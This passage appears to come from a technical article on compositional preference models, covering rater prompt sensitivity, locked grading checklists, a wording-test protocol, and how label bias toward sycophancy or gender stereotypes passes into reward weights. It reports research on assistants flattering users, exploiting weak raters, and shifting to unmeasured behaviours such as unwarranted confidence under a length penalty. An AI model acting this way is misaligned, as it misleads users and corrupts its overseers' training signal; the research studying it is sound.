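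Average accuracy rises with model size, but accuracy on individual propositions fluctuates. On 13 of the 21 propositions, the accuracies of the two smallest models add up to almost exactly 100%, as would happen if one model answered "yes" to nearly every reply and the other answered "no". Their answers on those propositions probably did not depend on the reply, and a high accuracy such as 94.4% may mean only that the answer the model nearly always gave was usually right. Mu and colleagues tuned the prompts on these same replies, which probably inflates the large model's accuracy somewhat.

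Fitted weights can sometimes make up for an inaccurate rater, as the ranking errors show. The smallest model was wrong more than half the time, yet the reward built on it ranked hard refusals correctly about 95% of the time. This is possible because the system uses the probability of "yes" rather than the answer itself. A model that always says "yes" may still give 0.99 when the proposition is true and 0.95 when it is false, and a regression can use that difference. On harmless requests, the fitted weights largely failed to make up for the rater's errors.

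In reinforcement learning, larger graders led to fewer needless refusals, while the rate of disallowed content stayed about the same. As grader size increased, the style of refusals got worse and then improved, and only the largest grader did well on both needless refusals and style. A weak rater also makes more mistakes that an assistant can exploit.

Larger raters aren't reliably less sensitive to their prompts. In tests by Kim and colleagues, reversing the scales reduced agreement more for the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 than for the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

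### Fixing the interpretation in advance

One remedy is to leave the rater less to interpret. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a rubric into a 20-item checklist once, before grading starts, and then locks the checklist so that every response is graded against the same text. The rater marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and must quote supporting passages, which a program checks against the response. If too few quotes match, the program caps the score. A final step uses some human grades to convert the scores to the human scale.

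Hong and colleagues tested RULERS with the original rubric, a paraphrase, and a version with its order reversed. They report that its agreement with human graders hardly changed, while direct scoring got much worse under the reversed order. They show these results only in a graph, but for their other experiments they give agreement figures, measured with a form of kappa that penalizes large errors more than small ones. When GPT-4o-mini was the rater and every method received the same final adjustment based on 200 human grades, RULERS scored 0.708 on argumentative essays and the next best method scored 0.546. On summaries the scores were 0.398 and 0.389, a gap well within the margin of error.

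Locking accounts for a modest part of this. In a separate experiment with the same rater, letting the model reinterpret the rubric each time lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.04. Leaving out the final adjustment lowered agreement far more on the argumentative essays, from 0.728 to 0.264. That loss matters less for a preference model, because a judge who scores every response two points too low gets a poor kappa but still picks the right response.

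Locking a checklist keeps it the same for every response, but also preserves any mistakes in it. Writing the checklist again might produce a different one. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the summary rubric three times, it kept the same three traits and 20 items, but the number of items that called for a quoted sentence varied, with a mean of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 7.2.

### What scalar reward models are sensitive to

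A scalar reward model has no feature descriptions to reword, but comparable choices arise in its training. Go and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each dataset and chose a learning rate five times as high for SHP as for HH-RLHF. The choice of 10,000 training pairs also affected their scalar models far more than their compositional ones. Kaufmann and colleagues raised a scalar model's accuracy by 3.3 points by stopping one training pass earlier, a larger change than the 2.5 points in the paraphrase test. A gap in the comparison data made Mu and colleagues' first human-label assistant refuse every harmless request.

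A scalar model's sensitivities are mostly fixed once training ends, so the developer can test the network and keep using it unchanged. A compositional model changes whenever somebody edits a prompt or a provider updates the rater. But a bad feature description is easy to find and rewrite, and refitting fourteen weights is quick once the new ratings are in. Repairing a scalar model usually means finding the problem in its data and training it again. Go and colleagues didn't measure the two kinds of sensitivity on a common scale, so their results don't show which is larger.

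### A test protocol

A developer can use a few thousand labelled pairs to measure how much wording matters in a particular model. The numbers below assume thirteen rated features and one call per feature.

1. Remove contradictions first. Every question should ask about a good quality, and 10 should always be the good end of the scale.

2. Write three paraphrases of each description and have people confirm that they ask for the same thing. Rate 200 varied responses twice with the original wording and once with each paraphrase, which takes 13,000 calls. The repeated run is needed because, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out, disagreement between wordings also includes the judge's own noise. Compare the runs by correlation, which ignores uniform shifts. If a feature correlates at 0.95 with its own repeat but at 0.6 with a paraphrase, the wording is at fault. If both figures are 0.6, the rater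 can't judge that feature reliably.

3. Fit the weights on 500 preference pairs and test them on 1,500 others. For each paraphrase, measure accuracy once with the old weights and once with refitted ones. If refitting restores the accuracy, the rater's reading changed in a consistent way. If it doesn't, the new ratings have lost information.

4. Compare the wordings on the same test pairs. If two versions disagree on 15% of the 1,500 pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.15/1,500), or one percentage point. The paraphrase test of Go and colleagues had a standard error four times as large, although it measured win rates instead.

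5. Pick the best of 16 responses to each of 100 prompts under every wording, and count how often the winner changes. Subtract the changes that occur when the original wording is simply run again. Each wording takes 20,800 calls.

6. Repeat the last three steps with another rater, refitting the weights. Compare the combined weights of overlapping features, such as readability and ease of understanding, because the individual weights are likely to move even if nothing important has changed.

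7. If the winner changes too often, average the ratings over several wordings. Xu and colleagues got 70% of the benefit of ten orderings from three, while running a single ordering ten times gave only 8%. Subasic and colleagues got 86% of the benefit of five wordings at about twice the cost of one, by using the extra wordings selectively.

8. Store the exact prompts and the rater's version with the weights. Rate the 200 responses from the second step again whenever either one changes, and refit before using the new scores.

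## Does a fixed feature list keep biased labels out of the score?

A preference model can predict its labels well and still reward something its builder doesn't want, because whoever made the comparisons favored it. Label bias is a systematic gap between the labels and the quality the builder is trying to measure. More labels only let the model reproduce this bias more exactly.

The usual worry about preference data is that labellers favour flattery, and how strongly they favour it depends on who they are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* looked at replies to users who had made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Voters on the public site Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset whose annotators, from five countries,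 slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

A compositional preference model offers two defences. If the list includes a feature for flattery, the builder can lower its weight or prevent it from being positive. If no listed feature registers flattery, the aggregator has no weight that could capture the labellers' preference for it. These defences conflict, because the first requires measuring the unwanted quality and the second requires keeping it out of the ratings altogether.

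### How much of the bias gets through

The case for leaving a signal out has a precise form, which Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked out for university admissions. Suppose that the people scoring applications add a_m points to every man's true score and a_f points to every woman's. A model then learns to predict the biased scores from some representation of each application, such as a list of feature ratings, that doesn't state the applicant's gender. If p is the probability, given that representation, that the applicant is a man, the best available guess at the added points is

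a_f + (a_m − a_f) × p.

With a_m = 2.5 and a_f = −2.5, an application that looks 95% likely to be a man's gains 2.25 points, and one that looks 5% likely to be a man's loses 2.25. If the representation contains no information about gender, p is the same for everyone, so the bias shifts all scores equally and doesn't affect who gets in.

To measure the bias of a finished model, Isley and colleagues borrowed a method from studies of hiring discrimination. They took each application, made one version with a man's name and pronouns and another with a woman's, and compared the two predictions. The part of the difference that comes from the labels is

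(a_m − a_f) × average of [p(male version) − p(female version)].

The bias in the labels is thus multiplied by how far the representation reveals the group.

Isley and colleagues tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then added an average of b points to the men's scores and subtracted an average of b points from the women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

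Their standard model used text embeddings of the applicants' résumés, essays, letters and transcripts. Swapping the gender cues changed the estimated probability of being a man by 0.912 on average, so at b = 2.5 the labels should transmit

2 × 2.5 × 0.912 = 4.56 points.

That is a very large advantage when most applicants score between 10 and 17. The total bias is smaller, about 3.9 points, because the embedding model favoured women by 0.67 points before anyone tampered with the labels. The measured biases matched the theory almost exactly. When the researchers admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women fell to almost zero at b = 2.5, and the average true score of the admitted class also fell.

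The 0.67 points have a different cause. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings lacked information that mattered to the officers and was more common among women, so the model used signs of gender instead. Adding features about academic performance removed this bias. A preference model can go wrong in the same way even when its labels are fair, if one of its ratings stands in for a quality missing from the feature list.

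### Named features against text embeddings

The alternative model used 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant. Of these, 335 concerned the applicant's academic record, 39 the letters of recommendation, 14 the essays and 8 work history. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series extracted the measures from the documents, and a linear regression weighted them, so the alternative is very close to a compositional preference model.

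Swapping the gender cues had practically no effect on this model's predictions at any level of injected bias. This is weak evidence against bias, because a model can pass the test by ignoring names and pronouns. Isley and colleagues also tried removing those cues before computing the embeddings, which guarantees that swapping them has no effect. A regression could still tell men from women in the redacted documents with an AUC of 0.812, compared with 0.996 before redaction, so biased labels could still influence predictions.

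The admissions results are the stronger evidence. At every level of injected bias, the model with named features selected the classes with the best balance of men and women and the highest true scores. The share of women in those classes stayed stable even when the bias was large.

The named features predicted the true scores best, but the embedding model and a model that combined both kinds of input predicted the biased scores better than the named features did. A builder who had only the biased scores, and picked the model with the lowest error on held-out applications, would have picked one that predicted the true scores less accurately. The same mistake is possible when comparing preference models by how many human choices they predict, because some of a scalar model's lead on that measure may come from predicting the labellers' biases.

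The admissions test suits named features unusually well. The officers who supplied the true scores also helped write the feature list, so it covers nearly everything they look for. Nobody has a comparably complete list for chatbot responses. The injected bias also depended only on gender, as the formula requires. But a real bias might be stronger for some kinds of application than for others.

### Bias that reaches the weights

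A list of legitimate features can still pass on some bias through its weights. Isley and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it, labels biased against women will make public service look less valuable than it is.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect might be. Suppose that half of the applicants are women, that they average 0.3 standard deviations above the overall mean on public service, and that men average 0.3 below it. If public service is the only feature in the regression, a bias of b = 2.5 lowers its weight by

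0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 points per standard deviation.

A man and a woman with the same record still get the same score, so swapping names doesn't reveal the bias. But the average woman loses 0.225 points and the average man gains 0.225. The resulting gap of 0.45 points is 9% of the five-point gap in the labels. With more features that differ between the groups, the score would reproduce more of the label gap.

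The same reasoning, applied loosely to preference scores, suggests how much of a bias toward flattery might reach the score. Suppose that labellers behave as if flattery were worth 0.5 points. A network that reads the whole text can usually recognize flattery, so it might give a frank response a 5% probability of being flattering and a flattering response 95%. It would then score the flattering response 0.45 points higher because of the bias. If the feature ratings only move the estimate from 40% to 55%, the aggregator would add only 0.075 points.

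None of Go and colleagues' fourteen features measures whether a response agrees with the user, although Sharma and colleagues found agreement to be one of the best predictors of choices in HH-RLHF. Agreement could still affect the score, most likely through the rating for general helpfulness, because the rater sees the user's message and may rate agreement as helpful. Go and colleagues did not test their models on deliberately biased labels.

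### Weights from a constitution

Gaebler and colleagues ran the fullest test of both defences in September 2026. They started from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into 329 criteria, each with a quotation from the constitution, a definition and a scale with a description of every level. Other models then graded sample responses repeatedly, rewrote criteria that gave inconsistent results and split those that mixed two behaviours. For example, they split a criterion on political balance into one that measures how fully a response argues for the left and another that measures how fully it argues for the right.

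Many of the criteria, such as one about holding firm against clever arguments for crossing an absolute limit, hardly ever distinguished between responses. Gaebler and colleagues kept 89, mostly those whose scores varied at least as much as answers to a yes-or-no question would if 10% of them were "yes".

Three open models, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 billion), each rated candidate responses on the 89 criteria. Each model also ranked the responses against the whole constitution by repeatedly picking the best fit from those left. The preference labels therefore came from AI models, not people.

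To fit weights to rankings, Gaebler and colleagues used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. A response's reward is a weighted sum of its ratings, and at each step the chance of picking it is

e^(its reward) / (sum of e^(reward) over the responses still available).

Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The best one has a 7.39/11.11, or 67%, chance of coming first. The next best then has a 2.72/3.72, or 73%, chance of beating the last, so the chance of the whole ranking is 67% × 73%, or 49%. With only two responses, the fit is the same logistic regression that Go and colleagues used. For each model, 800 rankings determined the 89 weights.

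On prompts where safety and helpfulness conflict, the weighted sums for Gemma and Qwen agreed with five existing neural reward models about as well as those models agreed with one another. The weighted sum for GPT-OSS agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was also lower on the other kinds of prompt. Gaebler and colleagues note that close agreement isn't necessarily a good sign, since the neural models may have learned biases of their own.

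### Correcting the weight on sycophancy

Gemma was given a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet its fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, meaning it tended to rank sycophantic responses higher, other things being equal. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The compositional model shows this tendency in a single weight, whereas a scalar model would have spread it over billions of parameters.

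Gaebler and colleagues wanted to penalize sycophancy, but their original criterion measured it badly because it relied on signs such as praise, which a good poem may deserve. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) show in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that such signs can be misleading. When they made human-written responses more receptive to the other person's view without changing the conclusions, standard measures classified the responses as more sycophantic. Penalizing an assistant based on those measures could make it colder without making its judgments more independent.

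The revised criterion tests whether the user's opinion changed each response. Suppose a user says they dislike a poem and the model rates it 2 out of 5. A grader removes the user's opinion from the request and sends the rest to a fresh copy of the model. If the fresh copy rates the poem 4, the original response moved towards what the user wanted to hear, and it gets a severity score from 0 to 4 for how far it moved. A second criterion records movement in the opposite direction, so that penalizing flattery doesn't reward contradiction.

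For both criteria, the penalty subtracts β × σ × severity from the reward, where σ is the standard deviation of the original reward among the candidates and β sets the strength. For example, if a sycophantic response with a severity of 2 has a reward 1.5σ higher than an honest one, it still wins with β = 0.5 because it loses only 1σ. With β = 1 it loses 2σ, so the honest response wins by 0.5σ.

Gaebler and colleagues used the modified reward to pick the best of five prepared responses to each of 1,000 poems and maths solutions, then fine-tuned the model to imitate those picks. They measured how much the model's rating of the same piece of work changed when the user said "I really like" it rather than "I really dislike" it, a test adapted from Sharma and colleagues. Stronger penalties made the difference much smaller for all three models. This also held for written arguments, which were not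 used in training. At the strongest penalties, the difference was smaller than in the existing models tested for comparison.

Some difference remained even when sycophancy took absolute priority over every other criterion. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of it to grading errors, because a penalty of any size will favour a sycophantic response if the grader has mistakenly marked it as independent. They suggest averaging several gradings.

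Scalar preference models allow a cruder correction. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations scored by the preference model used to train Claude 2. Best-of-n sampling with this model gave more truthful responses when the request was included. This method requires no feature list, but the builder has to know what to ask for and has no feature weight to check afterwards.

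A builder can also rule out wrong signs before fitting. Gaebler and colleagues refitted their models so that desirable behaviours could not get negative weights and undesirable ones could not get positive weights, except for the two political criteria, and got similar results. This constraint is weaker than a penalty. If the labels favour sycophancy, for example, its weight will usually be zero, so the model won't reward sycophancy directly but won't discourage it either.

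Sign constraints can also change weights unrelated to biased labels. In Go and colleagues' fit with Flan-T5-XL, for example, a constraint would probably set the negative weight on readability to zero and reduce the offsetting weight on ease of understanding nearly to zero. The predictions would hardly change, and the list of weights would be easier to read.

The same kind of editing can move a model along a trade-off that can't be settled from the labels. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones shifted all three models' answers to the right, even on political topics left out of training. Raising the weights on four helpfulness criteria made the models more helpful but also more willing to assist with harmful requests. The two adjustments had largely independent effects, although a strong emphasis on helpfulness made some of the most conservative versions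 more liberal. Scores on general knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, although some models scored lower than before fine-tuning.

### Leaving out the direction of a bias

Gaebler and colleagues tested the other defence on gender discrimination. A model was given a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one whose workers are at least 90% women and one whose workers are at least 90% men. The descriptions came in pairs that differed only in the name and pronouns. The researchers then corrupted the preference labels by flipping those that favoured the recommendation against the stereotype, each with probability q. They varied q from 0 to 1, and at q = 1 every label favoured the stereotype.

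They fitted reward models to these labels, used each one to choose responses for 1,000 new cases, and fine-tuned the open models on the choices. Assistants fine-tuned on the neural reward models' choices made more stereotyped recommendations as q rose. They also made stereotyped recommendations on a different task, recommending films to men and women. With the weighted criteria, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed, with or without sign constraints, so the constraints can't explain the result.

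The explanation is that the ratings contain almost no information about whether a recommendation fits the gender stereotype. One criterion measures whether a recommendation differs from what the model would say without knowing the person's gender, but not which gender benefits. Suppose that, for some description, the model would recommend dental hygienist if it saw no name. For Ashley, the stereotyped answer is also dental hygienist, so biased labels favour the response that matches. But for Michael, the stereotyped answer is electrician, so biased labels favour the response that differs. The two labels push the criterion's weight in opposite directions and roughly cancel out.

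The comparison favoured the weighted criteria in one respect. Gaebler and colleagues fitted them to 200 corrupted hiring labels and 600 untouched rankings from the other tasks, but fine-tuned the neural models only on 400 corrupted hiring labels. Refitting the criteria on the hiring labels alone would show how much this mattered. The cancelling argument doesn't depend on the result, but other criteria could still correlate with stereotyped answers.

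### Where the bias can come back

A fixed list protects against bias in the labels only if the features don't have the same bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalized responses that challenge the user's position, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

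The researchers trained a small model with reinforcement learning on 20 such rubrics and, for comparison, on 20 that prioritized the opposite values. The model inappropriately agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average under the first set and 36.9% under the second. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. Still, a builder who adds "supportive" to a feature list may in effect be adding a feature for flattery, and a model fitted to perfectly fair labels may still give that feature a positive weight.

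Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model against a current scalar reward model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
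| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a builder who checked only those would have missed the damage.

The same could happen to someone who lowers the weight on length in Go and colleagues' model. That model has no feature for unwarranted confidence, so the ratings wouldn't directly show an increase in it. Sycophancy might increase too. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. But the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy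 in their training runs.

A fixed set of test responses can't reveal this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that edits that remove a bias, shift it to another feature or overcorrect can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the true quality of every response is known. The outcome depends on which responses the assistant learns to write, which aren't in the set. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out substitution.

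Gaebler and colleagues tested the assistants they had trained and found that most of the other behaviours they measured stayed fairly stable. But they used the rewards only to choose among two to nine prepared responses per prompt, and they ran each setting once. They leave open how well the weights would work if an assistant were trained directly against the ratings, and they warn that optimization could shift to a behaviour missing from the criteria. To test an edited weight under stronger optimization, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the new reward for best-of-n sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning. They recommend starting from at least two different assistants and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.
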